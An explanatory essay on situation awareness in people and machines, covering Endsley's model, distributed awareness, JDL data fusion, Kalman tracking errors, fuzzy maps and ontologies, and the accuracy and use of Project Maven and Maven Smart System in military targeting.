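# Fusing human and computer situation awareness for real-time automated decisions in military and security settings

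## What situation awareness is in people and teams

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, developed the idea in the late 1980s, mostly by studying fighter pilots. It has since spread to air traffic control, surgery, driving and military command. Armed forces and security services now build situation awareness from both human judgement and software that merges sensor data, and they increasingly let that software recommend or make decisions in seconds. How well this works depends partly on people's own situation awareness, which researchers have studied extensively.

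In the operations room of a Royal Navy Type 23 frigate, for example, an anti-air warfare officer plans the ship's defence against air attack, using screens that a team of "picture compilers" keeps current. If an aircraft appears 40 nautical miles away, closing at 480 knots, and does not answer the radio, the officer has to notice it and read its height, speed and heading. The officer then has to work out what those readings mean. The aircraft is far from any civil air route and is descending towards the ship, which fits an attack better than a lost airliner. At 480 knots it covers 8 nautical miles a minute, so it will be overhead in five minutes. If it carries a missile with a range of 16 nautical miles, it can fire in three minutes.

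Mica Endsley, whose model dominates the field, first defined situation awareness in 1988 as perceiving "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. She calls these steps perception, comprehension and projection, or levels 1, 2 and 3. *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997), a report for the US Air Force, uses the same definition. Which elements matter depends on the person's job. A novice may see everything on the screen that an expert sees and still not understand what it means as a whole.

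The National Research Council's *Situation Awareness* (1998) observed that soldiers tend to use the term more narrowly, to mean only the positions of friendly and enemy forces, which is roughly level 1. It also distinguished situation awareness, a state of knowledge, from situation assessment, the process that produces that knowledge.

### How a person builds awareness

Attention is the main limit on situation awareness. People can take in only so much at once and hold only so much in working memory while they combine it. In a review of airliner accidents involving pilot error, Endsley attributed 31 per cent to poor awareness arising from attention problems.

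People direct their attention according to their goals. A pilot evading a missile looks for the missile and may fly into the ground, having forgotten the goal of staying clear of terrain. For this reason, Endsley and Jones advise against displays that automatically hide whatever is irrelevant to the current task. People need to search for the information their goals require, but also to notice striking signals and change their goals in response.

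Experienced people work around the limits with mental models, the internal accounts of how a system or situation works that they use to interpret and predict it. A pilot who sees several enemy fighters can match their arrangement to a known formation and anticipate the attacks that usually follow. The model also provides default values for missing details, so the pilot can act on incomplete information. Most of the American pilots lost in the air war over Vietnam were on one of their first ten missions, and the US Air Force set up its Red Flag exercises so that crews could form their models before real combat. The loss figures are consistent with new pilots lacking mental models but do not prove it, because more pilots fly early missions than later ones.

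The same models cause errors when events don't match them. Taylor, Endsley and Henderson ran an exercise in which some teams watched a video preview of a simulated bombing mission. Those teams did very well while events followed the preview, but were far more likely than the others to fall into traps that the experimenters had planted. In a study of US officers operating Patriot air-defence missiles, the order in which the officers received the same information also affected their engagement decisions, by as much as a factor of five.

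### Awareness, decision and outcome

The best-known military account of decision-making is the cycle of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel: observe, orient, decide, act. Each action changes the situation to be observed next, and the side that completes the cycle faster can dictate the fight. Endsley and Jones treat situation awareness as a more detailed description of observing and orienting. Senne and Condon (2007), in *Integrated Sensing and Decision Support*, add that for the two to match, observing and orienting must include projecting likely future states, which is not explicit in Boyd's first two stages.

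Boyd's diagram shows the decision as a separate stage, but in practice it can add little to the assessment of the situation. A study of 183 decisions by tactical commanders found that in 95 per cent of them the commander recognised the type of situation and took the action that went with it, with little comparison of alternatives. If commanders usually decide this way, the person or system that supplies the classification "hostile aircraft, attacking" has largely determined the response before the commander formally decides.

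People with good situation awareness can still make bad decisions, and people with poor awareness can still avoid a bad outcome. The frigate's officer may read the attack correctly and choose the wrong weapon. Another officer may mistake an airliner for a bomber and order a launch, but the launcher fails and the missile is never fired. Endsley found in simulated air combat that better awareness went with better performance only among pilots with the skill to use it, and that pilots with poor awareness could avoid disaster if they knew it was poor and flew cautiously. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance.

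Confidence therefore matters as much as accuracy. People who have a good picture but don't trust it will hesitate, while those who know their picture is bad will look for more information. High confidence in a bad picture is the dangerous combination, because people who have it act boldly and persuade others to follow. In 2003, a US Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado and killed the two airmen aboard. Salmon and colleagues cite this case in *Situation awareness measurement*, where they suggest that such friendly fire accidents may stem from poor awareness of one's own and enemy forces.

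### Measuring awareness

Researchers cannot observe situation awareness directly, so they have developed many tools to infer it. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of fourteen earlier reviews, counted 38.

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) has the best support. The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment and asks questions that have right answers. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, used questions of this kind in a flight simulation where participants managed fuel tanks among other tasks. Is this pump on? (Perception.) Is the level in that tank rising or falling? (Comprehension, since the answer depends on several pumps together.) Will the tank fall below its lower limit in the next 30 seconds? (Projection.)

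Across 152 studies, SAGAT detected the researchers' predicted difference in awareness 85.5 per cent of the time, rising to 94 per cent in the 64 studies that used it as intended. This test is generous because it treats every prediction as true and every failure to confirm one as a fault of the instrument. There is little evidence on SAGAT's reliability. Each new task also needs its own questions, based on a detailed analysis of the work, and the task must be paused to ask them, which is impossible during a real air attack.

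The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids the freeze by asking questions one at a time during the task, with the displays still visible. The experimenter records the speed and accuracy of the operator's answers. SPAM's sensitivity on the same test was only 64 per cent. Operators may put off a question until they are less busy, which biases the sample towards calm moments. In six of fifteen studies, the questions harmed performance or added to workload. None of the eleven studies that checked SAGAT for such an effect found one, although some reviewers still regard the freezes as intrusive.

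With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate their own awareness afterwards. This is easy to do and doesn't interrupt the task. But most studies find no significant correlation between SART scores and scores on factual questions. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload, and people who succeeded tend to rate their awareness higher regardless of what they knew. An operator who is confidently wrong would score well, so SART would miss the people a commander most needs to find. However, the evidence against self-ratings comes from a single analysis by Endsley, who also devised SAGAT.

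Physiological measurement could in principle be used during live operations. Smith and colleagues fitted 31 people with six kinds of sensor, including eye trackers and electrodes that record brain activity (EEG), and tried to predict their scores on the freeze questions. They measured predictive power as Q², where 1 is perfect prediction of data withheld from the model and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Their main model reached 0.36 for total awareness and 0.00 for comprehension. Combining separate predictions from each sensor raised these to 0.41 and 0.29, and a version with only EEG and eye tracking reached 0.48 for the total. Models trained on shuffled scores did worse every time, so the signal is real, but the researchers doubt that it is good enough yet for operational use. The models were also trained on other trials from the same people they were tested on, so the results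 are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a new operator.

### Teams, and where awareness resides

Almost all military decisions depend on more than one person's awareness. Endsley's extension of the model to groups distinguishes team awareness from shared awareness. Team awareness is the degree to which every member knows what they need to know for their own job. Shared awareness is the degree to which members have the same understanding of what more than one of them needs to know.

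An invented example shows the difference between team and shared awareness. The frigate's warfare officer needs six facts and the missile director needs five, making eleven needs in all. Both need two of the same facts, the aircraft's identity and its course. If the officer knows all six and the director knows everything except the identity, team awareness is ten out of eleven and shared awareness is one out of two. If both instead believe the same wrong identity, team awareness drops to nine out of eleven, but shared awareness rises to two out of two. Endsley and Jones regard this as the most dangerous state a team can be in, because no disagreement reveals the error.

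Team members who have trained together often hold similar mental models and draw the same conclusions from the same data without discussion; one study found that the better aircrews talked less. But rank can distort a team's judgment. Early research on bomber crews found that they tended to accept the pilot's view even when it was wrong and to neglect the navigator's and gunner's views even when those were right.

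All of this assumes that awareness is something in a person's head. Endsley and Jones say explicitly that information in a technical system is not awareness until somebody takes it in. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, reject this assumption. They define awareness as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system", and the system includes its equipment. In their example, a firefighter carries a gas analyser into a building. The analyser registers toxic gas above a threshold, the firefighter reads the meter and decides to leave, and the incident commander, seeing the firefighter pause in the doorway, pulls the crew back. On this view, the analyser, firefighter and commander don't need to hold the same information, as long as their different pictures are compatible and the right information reaches the right place in time.

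Stanton, Salmon and colleagues later took the criticism further in *State-of-Science*, arguing that the individual model assumes a single true situation against which people can be judged right or wrong, whereas experts often work from sparse mental pictures that correspond only loosely to the scene. Their example of a failure across a whole system is Air France flight 447, which crashed after ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected because the automation lacked airspeed data, and the crew did not understand why or realise that the aircraft had stalled. In *What really is going on?*, Salmon and Stanton conclude that the distributed approach best suits real collaborative work. Before *State-of-Science* appeared, Endsley had argued in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) that earlier critics' objections rest on misunderstandings of the model.

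The disagreement is partly about the word "awareness". Stanton and colleagues grant that a gas analyser has awareness "at least in the sense that" it holds relevant information, which Endsley has no reason to deny. Sarter and Woods had already called situation awareness just a label for a variety of mental activities. The two views differ in practice once a team includes a computer. Suppose the frigate's command system has correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the officer has not looked at that part of the screen. For Endsley, the team lacks awareness of the one fact that matters, and an investigator would find this out by questioning the officer. On the distributed view, the system holds the knowledge but has failed to pass it on, so the investigator should trace the route from sensor to console to person. This helps explain an accident but is less useful for judging whether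 the officer was in a position to authorise a launch, and the 2006 theory deliberately leaves out differences between individuals. The later review by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues recommends choosing the model to fit the problem, which seems right.

The National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022) draws on both views. It applies Endsley's definitions to software as well as people, and proposes that person and machine each maintain a current model of the task, of the other and of their own limits, with displays and communication keeping these models aligned. It adds that machine "self-awareness" means tracking one's own performance and doesn't imply consciousness. It treats how much the two need to share as an open research question. "Machine picture" is a neutral name for the computer's stored and continually updated representation of objects, identities, relations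 and forecasts.

A person's role in such a team is usually described by their relation to the control loop. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves each action. A human on the loop supervises and can only veto. A human out of the loop has no part in the process once the system is running. However, the National Academies use "on the loop" for operations so fast or so dense with data that the supervisor is not expected to step in before an error occurs, only to switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards. Supervising also tends to reduce the situation awareness a person needs to use a veto well.

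## How a computer builds a picture of a situation

A frigate's radar records echoes. Before the warfare officer sees a labelled symbol on the screen, a computer has to separate real echoes from noise, work out which ones come from the same object, estimate where that object is going and assign it an identity. This process, called data fusion, combines data from several sources into one estimate that is better than any single source could give. The result is the machine picture, and people in an operations room often have little other information.

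### The levels of data fusion

In 1987 a panel of the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US defence research body, sorted data fusion into levels. Researchers have revised the scheme several times since. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) describes a 2004 revision with levels 0 to 4. Some versions add a level 5 for the user.

| JDL level | What the computer works out | On the frigate | Nearest of Endsley's levels |
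|---|---|---|---|
| 0: signals | Which measurements reflect something real | An echo stands out from the clutter of the waves | Early perception |
| 1: objects | Where each object is, how it moves and what it is | One aircraft, 40 nautical miles away, closing at 480 knots | Perception |
| 2: situations | How objects relate to each other and to their surroundings | The aircraft is far from any civil air route | Comprehension |
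| 3: threats (later "impact") | What the situation could do to one's own goals | It could fire a missile in three minutes | Projection |
| 4: process refinement | How well the system is working and what it should collect next | The radar spends more time on this aircraft | None |
| 5: user | What the operator needs to see and can correct | The officer overrules an identity | None |

The JDL levels correspond only loosely to Endsley's, which describe what a person knows. The JDL levels are kinds of computation, and a system can run them in any order if it has the inputs. For example, an intelligence report that two squadrons have merged can go into level 2 without any radar data. Projection also starts much earlier than in Endsley's model, because software that tracks an aircraft at level 1 already predicts its next position.

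Levels 4 and 5 have no counterpart in Endsley's three levels, although level 4 has a role similar to human attention. The 2004 revision limits level 4 to measuring performance against the system's goals. *Situational Awareness* (2022), a review of military uses, describes the fuller version, in which the computer uses its picture of the situation to direct the sensors. Areas with objects of interest get high-resolution sensing and more computing power, and quiet areas get less of both.

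In the air-defence systems that Roux and van Vuuren describe, each sensor produces its own track of an aircraft. The software then merges these into a single "system track" and classifies it. A separate threat evaluation program ranks the tracks by danger, and another proposes weapons. Threat evaluation receives only tracks already labelled hostile or unknown, and it may treat all of them as threats. An airliner that the earlier stages fail to identify therefore enters the ranking as a possible target.

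Mistakes at a low level carry up to the higher levels. Roux and van Vuuren point out that good algorithms cannot make up for poor data, and they quote a warning that a badly designed fusion method can do worse than the worst single sensor.

### Tracking

Most tracking software repeats three steps. It predicts where each known object should be now, matches new detections to those predictions, and updates each estimate with its matching detection. The standard method for predicting and updating is the Kalman filter, which stores each estimate with its variance, the expected squared error.

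Suppose the computer estimated ten seconds ago that an approaching aircraft was 12.5 km away. At 480 knots, the aircraft covers about 2.5 km in ten seconds, so the predicted range is 10 km. The aircraft may have changed speed, so the filter increases the variance at each prediction, here from 3 to 4. The radar now measures 12 km, with a variance of 1. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is 2 km for the prediction and 1 km for the measurement.

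The filter then calculates how far to move from the prediction towards the measurement, a fraction known as the gain:

- Gain = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8
- New estimate = 10 + 0.8 × (12 − 10) = 11.6 km
- New variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

The new estimate lies closer to the measurement because the measurement was more precise. The new estimate also has a lower variance than either input, so the typical error falls to about 0.9 km. Fusion gives a better estimate than any single source in this sense, and the same arithmetic works for combining two radars.

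All of this assumes that the detection came from the right aircraft. To check, trackers usually compare the gap between prediction and detection with the expected error. Here that error is √(4 + 1), or about 2.2 km, so a gap of 2 km gives no reason to doubt the match.

But suppose the 12 km echo came from an airliner flying behind the attacker at the same speed, and the radar missed the attacker, which was at 9.5 km, on that sweep. The prediction of 10 km was wrong by only 0.5 km, but the updated estimate of 11.6 km is wrong by 2.1 km. The update also reduced the variance from 4 to 0.8, so the computer reports higher confidence in a less accurate estimate.

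On the next sweep, the filter predicts a distance of 11.6 − 2.5 = 9.1 km. This time the radar detects both aircraft, the attacker at 7 km and the airliner at 9.5 km. A tracker that picks the detection closest to that prediction takes the airliner again. The track keeps any label it had, so the airliner is now marked "hostile" and the attacker appears as a new, unidentified contact.

More advanced trackers keep several possible matches open over a number of sweeps, or use other evidence such as the code from an aircraft's transponder. They can also use knowledge of the surroundings. *Situational Awareness* notes, for example, that software can use vehicles' tendency to keep to roads. These methods make wrong matches rarer, but the filter's variance still covers only the errors its designers included in the model, which do not include swapped identities.

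### Adding meaning

Even a perfect track may not show whether an aircraft is attacking. Roux and van Vuuren divide that question into capability and intent. Capability is fairly easy to assess from an aircraft's type, weapons and distance. To assess intent, the software can use speed, heading, height, emissions from a fire-control radar and past behaviour, but these are indirect signs. Evidence of intent may also take almost any form and be scattered over a wide area and a long time. Nobody has a good model of how an individual enemy's mind produces behaviour.

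*Situation Awareness and Cognitive Modeling* (Kokar and Endsley, 2012) describes two ways of giving a computer this kind of interpretation. One is the fuzzy cognitive map, a network of concepts that each have a value, usually from 0 to 1, showing how far the concept currently holds. Links between concepts have positive or negative weights. To update a concept, the computer multiplies the value of each concept that links to it by the weight of the link, adds the results and keeps the total within the permitted range. It repeats this until the values settle.

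In a small invented map for the frigate, three concepts feed into "attack likely". "Closing fast" has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5. "Descending" has a value of 0.8 and a weight of 0.4. "On a civil air route" has a value of 0.1 and a weight of −0.7, since it counts against an attack. The total is 0.45 + 0.32 − 0.07 = 0.70. If the stored air routes are out of date and the aircraft is on a new one, the value of the third concept should be 1, and the same calculation gives 0.07.

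The maps that Kokar and Endsley describe are goal-directed, meaning they are structured around the goals of a particular job, the decisions each goal involves and the information each decision needs. The same reading would therefore carry different weight in a map for defending the ship than in one for keeping airliners safe. This is close to Endsley's idea of comprehension, in which the meaning of an element depends on what a person is trying to do.

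Kokar and Endsley report a test in which an expert could not tell a machine's plans for an infantry platoon from human ones. This shows that the method can produce plausible plans for a task that depends on judgement. It does not show whether the plans were good, since people also make bad plans, or whether the software could handle a false report or an enemy who did something unusual.

The result also depends on the judge and the number of plans. An expert who can tell machine plans from human ones 70 per cent of the time, given ten plans, would still get half or fewer right in about one test in seven. A failure to tell the difference is therefore weak evidence unless the test is large, and a single expert may be a poor judge. Designers build these maps from expert knowledge, so the machine's plans should somewhat resemble experts' plans anyway.

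The other approach is an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them. The computer uses inference rules to derive new facts from stored ones. For example, the frigate's computer might store that an aircraft belongs to a certain squadron, that the squadron belongs to an enemy force, that the aircraft carries a missile with a range of 16 nautical miles, and that it is 15 nautical miles from the ship. Under one rule, members of a unit belong to whatever force the unit belongs to. Under another, an enemy aircraft threatens any ship within range of its missiles. From these facts and rules, the computer can infer that the aircraft threatens the frigate.

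With an ontology, an operator can trace a conclusion back through the rules to find the fact that was wrong, but basic inference rules are strict. At 16.1 nautical miles, the same aircraft would not count as a threat, whereas a fuzzy map would lower the value slightly. Both methods require people to foresee which concepts will matter. In a system with no concept of an emergency, an aircraft with a broken radio and a sick passenger will register as abnormal.

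### Recognising objects in images

Radar tracking starts from distances and speeds, but much of the data armed forces now collect is imagery, in which the computer first has to find the objects. The Pentagon's Project Maven, launched in 2017, began with this problem because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch.

Developers train a detector on images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and named them. The trained model then draws its own boxes on new images, each with a label and a confidence score. Users set a minimum score, and the system hides detections that fall below it. Raising the minimum reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more objects.

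In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), who previously directed analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, considers two uses of computer vision mature. Change detection compares new images of an area with a baseline and flags differences. Object monitoring follows vehicles, ships or launchers over time. Telling similar objects apart is harder. An analyst may only need to know that a vehicle is a tank, but someone choosing targets may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90. Making that distinction requires detailed labelled images, which developers must keep updating as the enemy modifies and disguises its equipment.

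Detectors can also fail when the background changes. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, recounts the book's example of models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan but only 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training a single algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images.

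Even a correct detection may leave out what matters most. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 US raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two of the men inside died. A survivor said that they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected this claim. On either account, the software correctly detected a vehicle but did not establish who was in it or why it was there, which were questions for level 2.

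### Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System is the US military's main software platform for merging intelligence data and managing targets. The data company Palantir built it, and it takes in detections from Project Maven's computer vision along with many other feeds. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

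The system first collects the data. The version in use at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Many of these sources produced data in incompatible formats, and analysts used to transfer information between separate systems by hand. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

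Computer-vision models then search the imagery. When a model finds a possible target, the system draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen, and the user can confirm or correct the label. The system also shows the object on a shared map, along with friendly forces and any other data it has on the area.

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user next selects a detected target and asks for ways to strike it. The software lists nearby aircraft and weapons, ranks them and compares their time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same interface. Formally, the platform is a decision-support system because it proposes a course of action and a person decides.

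CSIS does not explain how the ranking works. Roux and van Vuuren describe two general methods from air defence, and the choice between them can change the recommendation. Suppose weapon A has a 90 per cent chance of destroying threat 1 and an 80 per cent chance of destroying threat 2, while weapon B's chances are 80 and 10 per cent. A program that deals with threats one at a time assigns A to threat 1 because it is the better weapon, which leaves B for threat 2. On average, this destroys 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 target. A program that considers both threats together assigns B to threat 1 and A to threat 2, which destroys 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 targets on average. An officer who sees only the top recommendation for threat 1 could not tell that it uses the only weapon likely to destroy threat 2.

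According to CSIS, language models also let users ask questions about the battlefield in ordinary language, search uploaded documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. A former technology chief for Maven told Manson that the models help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. Air Force Times reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude, working within the system, ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

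Claude no longer does this work. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, reports that the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products in October 2026 after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has instead expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

These models can interpret situations that nobody wrote a rule for, which removes one of the main limits of ontologies and fuzzy maps. They can also state false things fluently, and their summaries can hide uncertainty in the original detections. For example, a summary might report "six launchers" when each of the six detections has only a 60 per cent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the expected number of real launchers is 3.6, and the chance that all six are real is about 5 per cent.

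One way to reduce invented answers is to make the model work from a fixed set of documents. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built such a system for the Brazilian Air Force that runs without an internet connection. It divides military manuals into short passages, retrieves the 20 that best match a question, re-ranks them and gives the model at most five, with their sources. On a ten-question test about electronic equipment, the system scored 8, the same as the human analysts, and took 7.1 minutes, while the analysts averaged 26.5. But only four analysts took part, the questions were multiple choice, and no analyst used the system. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the tool would help someone identify a radar in a real image.

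Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Croxton, 2026). With one system, analysts don't have to copy information between screens, but a wrong label can reach everyone who uses the shared map, and there are fewer separate systems to check it against.

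### How accurate the detections are

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Air Force Times, repeating the figures, notes that Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The 60 per cent rate was an improvement on the first deployment in Somalia, where *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of the detections were wrong. Even then, the software once spotted a person hiding in bushes whom all the human observers had missed.

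A percentage given for a detector's accuracy can mean very different things. Suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. A detector finds 18 of the launchers and wrongly labels 1 per cent of the other vehicles, about 100, as launchers. It has found 90 per cent of the launchers and classified 99 per cent of all vehicles correctly, but only 15 per cent of the roughly 118 vehicles it labelled as launchers are launchers. An officer deciding whether to strike one of those vehicles needs the last figure. The published reports on Maven do not make clear what the 60 per cent figure measures.

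The Pentagon's later statements are more favourable but less specific. In May 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80 per cent (Defense One, 2025), but that figure does not measure accuracy. A year later the Pentagon's AI chief told Congress that advanced AI can sift large datasets faster and "often more accurately" than any analyst alone, but the statement gives no error rate (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). According to ArcaMax, a Pentagon memo of March 2026 promises rigorous testing standards for Maven Smart System as it becomes a permanent programme.

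Computer vision has improved since 2024, so 60 per cent is probably too low for Maven today, at least in conditions like those of its training images. Disguised targets are still hard to detect. The director of a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting picks up fewer than half of targets, because the rest are camouflaged. That is one manufacturer's estimate for a different system, but it comes from current combat.

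A low accuracy rate does less harm if the system's confidence scores show which detections are doubtful. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, detections marked 90 per cent are right nine times out of ten. In 2021 a US Air Force general said that an experimental targeting model had been right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence scores were 90 per cent. The general blamed unsuitable training data. Pierson adds that US intelligence agencies have little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores, so they fall back on checking everything by hand.

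### Whether a computer is aware

Endsley's definition of situation awareness can support an argument that some computers have it. The definition requires perception, comprehension and projection but does not require a person to do them, and some computers do all three.

The claim about perception is the easiest to accept if perceiving means registering an object and keeping the record up to date. A tracker can keep track of the ranges of fifty aircraft more precisely than an officer can keep track of the range of one. If perceiving also requires conscious experience, nothing about a tracker suggests that it has any. But the usual tests of situation awareness don't measure conscious experience. A simple program connected to the fuel tanks in the flight simulator that Smith and colleagues used could correctly answer every question asked while the simulation was frozen.

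A person who answers such questions correctly probably understands how the tanks work, because it is hard to answer them otherwise. But a program written for those questions can answer them just by doing the sums. To find out whether it also understands how the tanks work, a tester would have to change the situation, for instance by adding a leak that the designers did not plan for.

For that reason, it is harder to say that a computer comprehends a situation. An ontology that classifies an aircraft as a threat does relate facts to a goal, and other programs can act on the result, but it can't classify anything its vocabulary doesn't cover. Language models can handle a much wider range of situations, so machines are no longer limited to interpreting what their programmers foresaw. People also misread events that don't fit their mental models, as the bomber crews with the misleading preview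 did. The difference in comprehension between people and machines seems to be one of degree, and it depends on the system and the task.

Soldiers get most of their goals from commanders and are still considered aware, so the fact that a computer's goals come from somebody else doesn't show that it lacks awareness. A better objection is that a soldier can notice when a goal no longer fits the situation, while a threat-ranking program will keep ranking threats after a ceasefire unless someone has programmed it to account for ceasefires.

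How well a computer projects a situation forward depends on what it is projecting. Computers are far better than people at projecting the path of a missile, but they share human analysts' difficulties, listed by Roux and van Vuuren, in projecting an enemy's intentions.

The literature is divided on the remaining premise, that awareness does not need a person. Roux and van Vuuren treat situation awareness as purely cognitive, occurring in the operator and improved by data fusion. *Situational Awareness* cites a division of labour in which the machine does assessment, the user has awareness, and the two together reach understanding. Like the dispute between Endsley and Stanton's group over equipment, this disagreement is mostly about how to use the word "awareness", and no experiment could settle it.

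Engineers can test for two abilities beyond holding and updating a model. One is using the model to decide what to look at next, which systems with level 4 processing already do. The other is representing the model's own limits, which computers have a poor record of doing. After its wrong match, the Kalman filter in the example was off by 2.1 km while reporting a typical error of 0.9 km, and the Air Force's model was far too confident. If awareness includes knowing when one's picture may be wrong, these machines had little of it. Neither ability would settle whether a computer could be conscious.

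Much of the computer's picture is not updated continuously. A tracker revises an aircraft's position every few seconds, but a building's entry in a target database may stay the same for years until a person changes it. In February 2026, a missile hit a school in Minab, Iran. The American coordinates for the school reportedly came from intelligence that predated it.

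## What it means to fuse human and machine awareness

Human-machine fusion combines what people know with what computers infer, so that decisions are based on both. People use the word "fusion" for at least four arrangements, and a system can succeed at one while failing at another.

| Kind of fusion | What passes | Direction | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common display | Objects, labels and forecasts from the machine picture | Machine to person | The person who needs a fact does not take it in |
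| Joint estimate | A person's report and some measure of its reliability | Person to machine | The estimate is worse than the best single source, or counts the same evidence twice |
| Shared model | Goals, definitions and conclusions that use them | Both ways | Person and machine attach different meanings to a word or goal, and nobody notices |
| Operator monitoring | Signs of attention or workload, then a changed display or division of tasks | Person to machine, then back | The machine misjudges the operator, or changes something without the operator realising |

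The shared map in Maven Smart System is mainly a common display, although users can also correct its labels. Showing everyone everything is rarely the best design. The National Academies recommend a display tailored to each role, with filters that let a user briefly see a colleague's view. For example, bad weather matters to an air planner because it delays flights and to an army planner because it strands supply vehicles, and each may sometimes need to know how it affects the other.

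A joint estimate needs information to flow from people to the computer. Suppose a lookout on the frigate sees an airline's markings through binoculars and the officer enters this as evidence about the track. The software can then treat the lookout as another sensor that is sometimes wrong. But if the lookout had read the label "hostile" on a screen and then reported a hostile aircraft, the software would treat its own output as new evidence.

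Person and machine also need to agree on what is worth working out. With 50 aircraft on the screen there are 1,225 pairs, and each pair could be related in many ways, such as flying in formation, converging or sharing a base. Matheus, Kokar and colleagues (2005) point out in *SAWA* that the number of relations a system could track is potentially infinite, so users have to tell it which ones matter. Person and machine need to agree on goals too. If the frigate receives orders to protect a tanker ten miles away and nobody changes the threat-ranking program, the display may show every track correctly but rank an aircraft heading for the tanker low because it is no danger to the frigate.

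Operator monitoring is the least proven of the four. An eye tracker might detect that the officer has not looked at a new contact for 40 seconds, and the system might then sound a tone. But people can look at a symbol without taking it in, and even Smith and colleagues' best model, which used brain and eye signals, explained only about half the variation in awareness scores. The National Academies list as an open question whether a computer's awareness of its operator's state improves performance at all. They also ask how to help the operator understand any change the computer makes in response, since an unexplained change to the screen could reduce the operator's awareness.

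### From an SOS to a decision

Kokar and Endsley illustrate the shared model with an injured hiker. The hiker sends an SOS, a computer infers a situation from it, and a dispatcher decides what to do. With some invented details, the steps could be these:

1. At 16:40 a phone sends "SOS", its owner's identity and a position.
2. The computer looks up "SOS" in its ontology, or formal vocabulary. There, an SOS implies a person in distress, a place and a need for somebody to respond. The owner registered for a mountain route that morning, so the computer classifies the situation as "injured hiker".
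3. That classification makes other facts relevant. The computer retrieves the time of sunset, 18:00, and finds that the nearest rescue team needs 90 minutes on foot. A team leaving at 16:50 would arrive at 18:20, after dark.
4. The dispatcher sees "injured hiker, north slope, dark before foot team arrives", phones the hiker and learns that the injury is a broken ankle and that the hiker has shelter.
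5. The dispatcher knows that fog is closing in on the helicopter base and sends the foot team with lamps and a stretcher. The dispatcher also enters the ankle injury and the shelter into the record, where the team can read them.

The phone sent only a few dozen characters, but the computer used knowledge it already had to give the dispatcher a description of a problem with a deadline. If an ontology contains 64 types of situation, six yes-or-no answers can identify one, because 2⁶ = 64. The sender doesn't have to transmit what follows from the type, such as the need for a rescuer, because the receiver can work it out. The computer can likewise send the dispatcher just the words "injured hiker", as long as both draw the same conclusions from them.

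That condition can fail without anyone noticing. The hiking app's designers may have intended "SOS" to cover people who are lost, while the dispatch system treats it as a report of injury. The hiker in the example hadn't reported an injury before the phone call. The computer filled it in as a default, much as an experienced pilot fills in missing details from a mental model. A better display would show "injury inferred, not reported", so the dispatcher would also know what to ask first.

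### What a team has to share

*Supporting Human-AI Teams* (Endsley, 2023) divides what people and AI systems need to know into taskwork, agent and teamwork awareness. Taskwork awareness concerns the job, such as where the hiker is and when it gets dark. Agent awareness concerns the state of those doing the job. On the frigate, that would include whether the radar is working normally, how far to trust the classifier in heavy rain and whether the officer is overloaded. Teamwork awareness concerns how they are working together, such as who is calling the aircraft on the radio and who may order a launch.

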